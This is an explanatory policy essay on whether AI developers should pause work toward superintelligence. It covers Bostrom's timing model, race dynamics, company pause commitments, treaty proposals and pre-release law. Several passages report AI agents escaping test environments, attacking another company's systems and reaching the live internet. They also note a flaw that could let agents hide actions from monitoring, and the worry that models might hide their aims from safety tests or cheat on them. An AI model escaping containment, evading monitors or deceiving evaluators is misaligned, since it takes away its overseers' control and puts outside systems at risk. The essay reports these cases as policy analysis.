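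Rules like those for drugs might not be strict enough for AI either. A drug company can make a dangerous compound in its own laboratory because the compound will stay in its flask, but an AI might not stay contained. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked another company's systems. A safety review before sale would have come too late to prevent this.

Strict rules can also do harm. If they keep a useful drug off the market for a year, some patients die who would have lived. Regulators therefore accept dangerous side effects in a drug for people who would otherwise die of cancer, but those patients can decide for themselves whether to take the drug.

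### Did anyone agree to this?

Häggström accepts that no project affecting everyone could go ahead if every person had a veto. He wants collective consent instead, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In a later essay, *Full speed ahead!*, he asks for the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence.

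The Future of Life Institute made a similar demand in October 2025. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and control it, and until there is "strong public buy-in". Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon were among the first to sign, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). One copy of the statement's page shows 71,390 signatures.

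Both conditions are needed, because public support wouldn't make an unsafe system safe, and companies would still need the public's consent to transform everyone's life even if scientists agreed that the system was safe. The statement doesn't define scientific consensus or strong public buy-in, so its signatories could disagree about whether either condition had been met. It also covers only superintelligence, and its introduction describes other AI tools favorably.

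American polls suggest that the second condition is far from being met. The firm Bryson Gillette (2025) surveyed 2,000 US adults for the institute that autumn and reported the results in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development*. The survey described superhuman AI as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". When respondents were asked how it should be developed, 64% chose either never or only once it was confirmed to be safe and controllable, including 30% who chose never. Only 16% wanted companies to develop it through normal business processes or as fast as possible.

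In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, which also campaigns on AI, surveyed 1,007 likely US voters for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). It found that 82% agreed, and 8% disagreed, that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. People tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, so forced choices are more informative:

| Choice offered | First option | Second option |
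|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety standards or a ban | 66% | 21% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Formal review, as for new drugs, or a light touch | 68% | 20% |

The ban would have stopped any AI more powerful than today's until research proved it safe. Most voters therefore wanted neither an immediate halt nor unrestricted development by companies. This is compatible with the 82%, because someone can want better AI next year and still oppose AI smarter than people.

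Both organisations want stricter rules, and the wording of their questions may have affected the answers. Bryson Gillette told respondents that many researchers think superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within "months or even weeks", which would alarm many people. It also told them about the possible benefits. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), which doesn't come from campaigners, found that US adults have mixed views about AI in general. These results don't conflict, because someone can have mixed views about AI and still oppose superintelligence. But they all come from the US, which has about 4% of the world's people.

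### The case that delay also kills

Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book did much to spread the worry about superintelligence, now offers an argument for not waiting long. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who may die during a dangerous operation but will certainly die without it. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, in which a player risks death for no good reason. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure most of the diseases that kill them, including ageing.

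Bostrom assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If a superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, only about 0.07% of people would die each year, for an average of 1,400 more years. Suppose that launching it has a probability x of killing everyone at once. The launch raises average life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%.

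This compares launching now with never launching. The choice is different if developers can make the AI safer by waiting. Suppose the risk today is 20% and 0.8% of people die in a year, roughly the world's current rate.

- If a year's work lowers the risk by 2 points, to 18%, the share of people who can expect to live on is 0.992 × 0.82, or 81.3%. That beats the 80% from launching now.
- If a year's work lowers the risk by only half a point, the share is 0.992 × 0.805, or 79.9%. Launching now is slightly better.

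Waiting a year is worthwhile if the resulting fall in risk, divided by the current chance of survival, is greater than the yearly chance of dying. If the risk is now 20%, waiting breaks even when the risk falls by about 0.6 percentage points over the year.

Bostrom's own model makes waiting look worse. It assumes a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, because that gives people an average of 40 remaining years. At that rate, a fall of 2 points only just makes up for the delay. The actual death rate is lower because many people are young and unlikely to die soon. The actual rate is the better guide for a delay of a year or two, so his model overstates the harm of a short delay about threefold.

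His formula for the best delay in years is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the risk today, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after superintelligence. If the answer is negative, the best delay is zero. The formula gives these delays:

| Risk today | Risk falls by 1% of itself a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
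|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

The longest delays are justified when safety work moves at a moderate pace. If it is very slow, waiting achieves little unless the initial risk is very high, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough.

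Some of the launches are not cautious, even though the delays look it. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, the formula gives a launch threshold of about 19% risk. Using the actual death rate lowers the threshold to about 6%, but that is too low if the delay is long, because people alive today become more likely to die as they age.

### A pause at the end

Bostrom also considers a more realistic case, in which researchers can't study a superintelligence until someone has built it. He expects safety work to go fastest just after it is built, when they can examine the real system and use its help. He concludes that the best plan is often "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means building the system quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment.

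He adds safety tests that a dangerous system is more likely to fail. Developers should then launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. But this works only if a system can't hide its aims from the testers.

Bostrom and the signatories of the *Statement on Superintelligence* disagree most sharply over this plan. They want a scientific consensus on safety before anyone builds a superintelligence. He thinks much of the knowledge needed for that consensus may come only from having one, in which case their ban might never end. But if the signatories are right, a superintelligence built under his plan may cause a catastrophe before anyone learns how to make it safe.

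In his main models, Bostrom places the risk of extinction at the moment of launch, although he accepts that AI close to human level could make the world more dangerous beforehand. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) counts the danger during a pause separately. An extra month of research protects people later but exposes them for another month to the AI that already exists, so it is worthwhile only if the later protection outweighs the added danger. A long pause is therefore safer before developers build a dangerous system than after, unless they can contain it reliably.

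### What would change the answer

The 97% depends on very long lives. If superintelligence gave people only 60 more years instead of 40, the break-even risk would be 33%. Discounting future years at 3% a year, Bostrom's medium value, lowers the 97% to 44%, because most of the 1,400 years are then worth almost nothing today. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining years or die immediately. But with the modest risk aversion he takes from health economics, and no discounting, the break-even risk is still about 93%.

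Counting future generations makes a much bigger difference. If we mainly want humanity to survive, what matters is the yearly chance that something other than AI, such as an engineered pandemic, wipes out humanity, rather than the yearly chance that a person dies. If that chance is 0.1% and the risk from AI is 20%, waiting another year would be worthwhile even if it lowered the AI risk by only 0.08 percentage points. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that very long delays could be right on this view.

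Even so, some risk might be acceptable. Binder, in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk.

If the risk doesn't fall with time, waiting only adds deaths. The choice is then whether to build superintelligence now or not at all, and for people alive today the 97% limit applies again. If we count future generations, accepting a 20% risk that can't be reduced would make sense only if humanity otherwise had more than a 20% chance of dying out and superintelligence would remove that danger.

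Some models assume the opposite, that waiting helps greatly. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed and 40% after a 12-month pause. On those numbers, a year's delay more than doubles the chance of survival, and hardly anyone could justify refusing it. But such arguments depend on how much a year of safety work lowers the risk, which nobody has measured.

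### Growth against extinction

The economist Charles Jones studied a similar trade-off in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). As Bostrom summarises it, society can run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction, and must decide when to switch it off.

In a simple version of the problem, suppose AI makes incomes grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and people value a year of life at six times a year's income. Running the AI for another year then gains them 10% of their income, against an expected loss of 1% of six times their income, or 6%, so they should keep going. As they get richer, extra money matters less to them and staying alive matters relatively more. They should stop once a year of life is worth ten times a year's income, because the gain and the loss are then equal.

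How long people should run the AI depends on how quickly extra income loses its value to them. If each doubling of income is worth as much to them as the last, they should run it for 40 years, by which time incomes have grown about 55-fold and the total risk of extinction has reached 33%. If each doubling is worth only half as much as the one before, they should stop after about four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%.

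Most people in rich countries already have enough to eat and somewhere to live, so wealth alone is a poor reason to risk extinction. Longer lives are a better reason, and Jones found that people should tolerate a much higher total risk if AI also lowers death rates. This brings his model closer to Bostrom's.

### Replies to Bostrom

Bostrom's paper alarmed Häggström, who objects in *Full speed ahead!* that it leaves out future generations, although Bostrom's earlier work helped make them central to the subject. He also thinks most people would laugh at the idea of accepting even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. And he finds it shockingly elitist that the paper doesn't discuss consent.

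Bostrom anticipated the first objection. In his preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he explains that he had planned to analyse the interests of future generations too, but put this aside to keep the paper from growing even longer. He also says his results don't support any particular policy on their own. But Häggström thinks researchers are responsible for which half of an analysis they publish first, especially when company leaders may welcome the result.

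Bryson Gillette's poll gives some support to Häggström's point about preferences. It found that 58% of Americans considered ending disease, ageing and death a good reason to develop superhuman AI, but 64% wanted it only once it was safe, or never. Many people evidently see the benefit Bostrom describes and would still wait for it. They might have answered differently if the pollsters had told them how many people die each year.

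Another problem with Bostrom's simple model is that it relies on average lifespan, which can rise even when the way of raising it is monstrous. He explains in a footnote that the risk x can also stand for the share of people who die when someone launches a superintelligence. The model therefore treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as certain death for 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would call the second an atrocity, and the first is arguably worse, because it would probably leave nobody to carry on.

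Averages also don't show who gains. Bostrom notes that old, sick and poor people have the most reason to want superintelligence soon, while the young and comfortable can wait. Giving extra weight to people who are badly off, as many ethical theories do, makes the best launch date earlier. This argument is more than an excuse for greed. A 75-year-old with cancer might reasonably accept a risk that her granddaughter would not, though a launch would impose the same risk on both of them.

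### Disagreements about facts and values

Two people can share all their values and still disagree about whether to wait. If both care only about people alive today and put the current risk at 20%, someone who expects a year of safety work to lower it by 2 percentage points will wait, while someone who expects half a point will launch. Better evidence could settle their disagreement, as well as how dangerous superintelligence is, how much it would lengthen lives, and whether weaker AI could cure the same diseases with less risk.

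Even if they agree that a year's delay would lower the risk by half a point, they will disagree again if one of them starts to count future generations. No experiment can show which of them is right, how much a distant year of life is worth, or whether a good outcome can excuse a lack of consent.

Developers can't justify going ahead just by pointing to this uncertainty. If they argue that delay would cause deaths, they should be able to state how large they think the risk is, how fast it is falling, and whose lives they are counting. With Amodei's 10% estimate of the risk, for example, delay would be worthwhile for people alive today if a year of work lowered the risk by more than about 0.7 percentage points.

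### Selling today's models and training stronger ones

There is little basis for saying that most sales of today's models risk everyone's life. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe, and a company can usually withdraw a faulty model from its own service. Some sales may still be wrong for other reasons. OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o even though expert testers had found it slightly off. The company didn't understand the danger, so "negligent" describes the release better than "reckless". A company that knew its chatbot was harming vulnerable users and delayed a cheap fix to protect its revenue would be reckless, even if human extinction weren't at stake. Releasing open weights needs a stronger justification than selling access, because nobody can recall the weights after release.

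The charge of recklessness applies better to training stronger models, especially as they approach the ability to take over AI research. Much of the danger begins before any sale. Häggström points out that a company has to give staff access to a model to test it, so if the model is dangerously good at manipulating people, the testers are its first targets. To protect them, the company would need to know the model was safe before testing its safety.

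Customers' money also pays for training the next model. That doesn't make each sale reckless, because a company could spend the money on safety or on better versions of what it already has. But a company that uses the money to race towards superintelligence can't defend the race by showing that its current chatbot is safe.

Developers might still have a defence if releasing systems in stages is the only way to learn how to make stronger ones safe, or if less careful rivals would build superintelligence anyway. Without such a defence, a developer would be reckless to build a superintelligence, even if it never sold one, if it believed there was a 10% chance of killing everyone and could lower that chance by waiting.

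## Could AI developers wait, and would waiting work?

A single developer can wait, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each delayed some training for a few weeks. But a developer that waits alone may only lose its lead to a less careful rival. A longer wait would probably have to include all the leading developers, in China as well as the US, and nobody has a proven way to check that they were all complying.

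### Why developers who fear the risk go ahead

A company close to building a very powerful AI that it thinks might be dangerous could cause a catastrophe by hurrying, but if it waits, someone less careful could cause one instead. Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, called this the deployment problem and compared it to a race through a minefield in which a single mine could kill all the racers. He thinks the danger would remain even if safety added only 10% to the work, because some developers might skip the extra work. He also warns that a company can easily persuade itself that its systems are the safest and that it should therefore go first.

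Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model the problem mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). The first team to finish wins, and the more precautions the winner took, the more likely its AI is to be safe. In a race between two companies, if full precautions would take a year and the leader is three months ahead, its lead L is 0.25 years. The stakes are set by e, which measures how much each company minds losing to a rival whose AI is safe, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

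If the leader spends s years on precautions, the follower can overtake only by spending less than s − L. Its AI would then have at best an s − L chance of being safe. If it stays behind, the leader's AI has a chance s of being safe, which is worth s(1 − e) to the follower. It will therefore overtake if

s − L > s(1 − e), or s > L/e

The leader can't safely spend more than L/e on precautions, which gives these results:

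| What a rival's safe AI is worth, compared with one's own | Leader's precautions | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 months | 75% |
| Half as much | 6 months | 50% |
| Three-quarters as much or more | 12 months | 0% |

The companies in the last row still want to win, but they don't mind losing enough to take the risk. Adding more teams usually makes the race closer and so more dangerous. Less obviously, the risk in the model also rises when teams know more about each other's progress, because a leader who can't see a rival close behind has less reason to cut corners.

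Unlike the companies in the model, real developers may attract customers and staff by being careful. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), relies on this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he describes a "Race to the Top" in which rivals copy good safety practices, partly to attract recruits. He admits that this works best if Anthropic leads, and that its lead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore encourages others to join the race towards superintelligence, while even its own safety standards remain "woefully inadequate".

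Money adds to the pressure, because investors who pay for faster progress will expect to see it. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, the largest such sale on record, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The Bulgarian report *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) notes that the company had repeatedly warned investors that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests. Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call to slow down, but his company xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its work, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

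### What promises to stop have been worth

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became dangerous faster than its safeguards improved. Version 3.0 dropped that promise in February 2026, and Anthropic would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Since April 2025, the framework has let OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protection.

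Both exceptions make sense for a company in a race, but they make the promises weakest when the race is closest, which is when the model predicts the fewest precautions.

The companies have nevertheless paused some work. In September 2026 OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after one of them used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted systems. The agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws it found and resumed training on 1 October, after an 11-day pause.

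The pause achieved something, since OpenAI's next model can't use a flaw that the company has already found and fixed. But outsiders had to take OpenAI's word for much of the result. METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in a review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but that the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

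As a precaution, Anthropic moved pre-training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks that Amodei announced on 30 November. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work, and had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited internal use of another, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. Amodei said he would extend the delay if the company had not made enough progress by January.

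Six weeks is a sacrifice when the leading US companies are only months apart. If Anthropic now improves its models twice as fast as it used to, six weeks of progress equals about three months at the old pace. But smaller research projects continued, and Anthropic had released two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, earlier that month. Neither company has shown that it would wait for a year or while a rival overtook it.

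### Slowing down together

Amodei no longer thinks voluntary delays by one company are enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argued for slowing the whole industry because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His essay links to *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from AI company employees.

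He thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for developers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. Now he believes that an extra year or two of alignment research on current models could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan starts with embedded evaluators, outsiders with employee-like access who check whether a company keeps its safety commitments. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits, with help from governments because competitors that coordinate on their own may break the law. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

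In November Amodei turned this into proposals for legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, and regulators could block the training or the use. His most original proposal would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. After finishing a model that advances its abilities, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build a stronger one. Anthropic is experimenting with a 14-day wait.

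The table shows estimates of how many generations of AI a company could build in a year if each generation had to wait before working on the next.

| Time AI needs to build its successor | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 days | 36 | 15 | 5 | 4 |

The limit would have little effect today but a large one during a fast takeoff, because a 90-day wait would hold a company to about four generations a year, however good its AI became. But the rule wouldn't limit how much each generation could improve on the last, and one large improvement could be enough to produce an AI nobody can control. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, calls the waits "too fast" and says nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

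OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes a limit on ability itself. Developers would agree not to train models beyond a certain level until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* he suggests basing this level partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the correct first piece of the text (a word or part of a word), p₂ is the probability it gave to the correct second piece, and so on through all N pieces. On OpenAI's main test, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and its latest models below 0.8. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct piece rose from 37% to 40% and then to more than 45%. These small improvements were enough to turn a chatbot into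 a system that can break into computers.

Such a shared limit would be simple to state but fairly easy to get around. Mint's *Explained* reports that Pachocki concedes that companies test their models on different texts, and that letting a model reason before it answers makes it much more capable without lowering its perplexity. A company could therefore stay within the limit and keep building stronger AI by other means. He also recognises that publishing the figures shows competitors where OpenAI stands. In the race model, that increases the danger unless the figures help everyone agree to stop.

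### Stopping altogether

Other people want development to stop until AI is safer. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, describes how companies could do this case by case. Developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses the relevant work and tells the others, who pause similar work too. They study the danger, add safeguards and resume only when they meet agreed safety thresholds. The scheme removes some of the advantage of ignoring a failed test, but it depends on tests that models can't recognise and cheat on.

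Lifland and colleagues, who expect AI to take over AI research in 2027, want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They point to a plan called *AI 2040* for the agreement. Paul Christiano, who is similarly alarmed, wants a pause until alignment and security are much better, according to Mowshowitz. They are all asking for more than Amodei, who calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable".

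Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, two researchers at the AI Futures Project, think regulating AI models one at a time will fail. According to Common Dreams, they argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably predict how dangerous a model might become. Official approval might then give companies an excuse to continue. A general pause avoids this problem because nobody has to judge each model, but it stops work on models that would have been safe.

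The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has drafted a treaty for such a pause. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the US and China. Members would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations, monitor those that use between 10²² and 10²⁴, and keep all but the smallest groups of AI chips in registered buildings that inspectors could visit. They would also ban research that makes superintelligence easier to build, but people could keep using many existing AI systems.

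The ban on research is the most intrusive part, but the limit on training would soon become ineffective without it. If better algorithms made every calculation three times as effective each year, then after two years a permitted training run could achieve what would take nine times as much computation today. Members would have to keep lowering the limit, and they might eventually need to monitor computers that universities and small businesses own.

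Some campaigners object to any plan that restricts only what companies sell. In *Alex Amadori's Shortform*, Alex Amadori of ControlAI argues that governments must restrict development worldwide. Musk has suggested that research is unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold the results from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. His approach would protect customers but would not remove the danger from companies' internal use.

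### Why Trump and Huang oppose slowing down

President Donald Trump has vowed never to "stifle" AI. His administration called its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, and treats an American lead over China as a matter of economic and military power. If two countries are competing for such power, a country that slows down alone risks its own security.

Trump prefers companies to police themselves. On 29 September he and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. It might still help if it gets embedded evaluators into companies that didn't already want them, but a company that found complying too expensive could ignore it.

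Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, gives a different reason. In Paris in June 2025, he said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei had said about AI. He argued that developers make technology safe by working in the open, where others can examine it, rather than by restricting it to a few companies that declare themselves responsible. That is a reasonable objection to letting Anthropic judge its own safety, though embedded evaluators would partly answer it. It is a weaker objection to a pause that applies to everyone. Huang also has a financial interest in the outcome, because developers would need fewer of Nvidia's chips if they stopped training larger models.

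### Would a pause help China?

Amodei's main argument against a pause is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Chinese models are generally 6 to 12 months behind American ones, according to Mathur. A six-week delay uses up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead, so the US could delay a few times and still be ahead. A year's halt by American companies alone could erase the lead.

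Amodei would protect the lead partly by restricting exports of advanced chips, which would slow China down while American companies spent more time on safety. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is more secure than Amodei suggests, because catching up is easier than advancing the frontier. But it is hard to predict what Chinese companies would do once they had nobody to follow.

Racing may also help China. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the method and perhaps the model itself. Racing would then mainly give both countries a dangerous AI sooner. Better security reduces the risk of theft but takes time to build, which is one of Anthropic's reasons for its delay.

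The objection applies much less to a pause that includes China. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support one if every relevant country took part. He might not, because his other reasons against a pause would still apply: AI has great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely.

In September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on advanced AI, with another exchange due by November. Countries can warn each other about a runaway AI without much trust, but to stop training, each would need far more confidence that the other had stopped too.

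### Would open-weight models catch up?

Downloadable models are only a few months behind the best closed ones, so if the leading closed companies paused for six months, their open competitors might catch up. Anyone could then use an AI as strong as the ones that prompted the pause, without the closed companies' safeguards.

Open-weight models are a serious problem for a voluntary pause but a smaller one for a legal limit on training, because their developers also need large data centres to train a frontier model and the same limit could apply to them. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from China, so the seriousness of the problem depends largely on whether China would agree to the limit.

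Even during a worldwide pause, users could keep improving models they had already downloaded. Further training takes much less computing power than training a new model from scratch. A pause would therefore be more effective if it began before someone released the weights of a truly dangerous model.

### Would stored-up chips cause a sudden jump?

If companies stopped training larger models but kept buying chips, they could train a much larger one when the pause ended. If computing capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, as they have recently, developers would have about 10 times as much effective computing power after a one-year pause and 100 times after two years. They might then skip the intermediate models, whose small failures would have warned them about larger failures.

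The jump would probably be smaller than this, because companies would have less reason to buy chips they couldn't use for training, though they would still need some to serve customers. A ban on research into better algorithms, like the one in the treaty, would make the jump smaller still.

Governments could also end the pause gradually. For example, they could let companies double the computing power of their training runs, then require 90 days of tests before the next doubling. Companies would need about ten months to increase computing power tenfold, and they would see several models along the way. Stored-up chips are a good reason to plan how a pause ends, but not a decisive reason to avoid one. They are most dangerous if a pause ends suddenly because one country starts training again.

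### Could anyone check?

Anthropic suggested in June 2026 that the world should have a way to slow or pause AI development, and mentioned treaties on intermediate-range missiles as a loose model. It said the leading developers would need a credible way to prove they had complied, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

The 1987 missile treaty between the US and the Soviet Union let inspectors count missiles and watch factory gates. Inspectors could also find AI data centres, which are large and use a great deal of electricity. But they wouldn't know whether the chips inside were training a new model or answering customers' questions, because the same chips can do both. Better algorithms are even harder to detect, since a small team can develop them and send them abroad in a file. The Council on Foreign Relations'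 *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* accuses Anthropic of understating how hard it would be to control AI that improves itself.

Evaluators who work inside an AI company could see things that outside inspectors can't. According to Mother Jones, Anthropic says it is giving six people from METR much the same access to its offices and researchers as employees have. Amodei compares such evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. However, bank supervisors have legal powers, while METR depends on the company's permission. Some METR staff also have close friends at AI companies. Mowshowitz reports that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators access to everything an employee could see, partly to protect trade secrets.

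Evaluators still make cheating harder, because a company would have to hide a large training run from people who work in its offices and talk to its researchers every day. China and the US would probably not admit each other's evaluators on those terms. Tracking chips is the more realistic option between rivals, and it works best while only a few companies can make them.

### What the law requires before release

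Neither the EU nor the US requires a company to get government approval before it releases a frontier model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission has more power than American states do, because it can fine the developer and order it to withdraw a model, but it would normally act only after the model was on sale.

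California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a report on it. They must also summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law is unusual in covering AI that a company doesn't release. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar aims. Both laws exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from some duties, as Lawfare notes. Under either law, a company that honestly reported a large risk could still go ahead.

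Amodei supported both laws, but said in June that transparency was no longer enough. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that he wants mandatory tests like those for aircraft, and an agency that can block or withdraw a model. He listed four dangers to test for, including loss of control and automated AI research. In November he extended the proposal to models that companies use only internally, since testing before sale would be too late for them.

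Congress has both much stronger and much weaker proposals than this. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI until comprehensive federal rules were in place. An industry draft from October would override certain state laws and let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent threat of catastrophe.

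Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a group that studies AI law, says the industry draft is the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted. Amodei now says states should be free to adopt stronger rules than federal ones, and that obeying a safety law should not protect companies from being sued. He has promised to make strong legislation one of his top priorities. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, though Trump could still veto their bills. Bullock expects Anthropic to keep opposing strong laws. To test this prediction, he proposes that someone write the bill Amodei describes and that Anthropic then say publicly whether it supports the bill.
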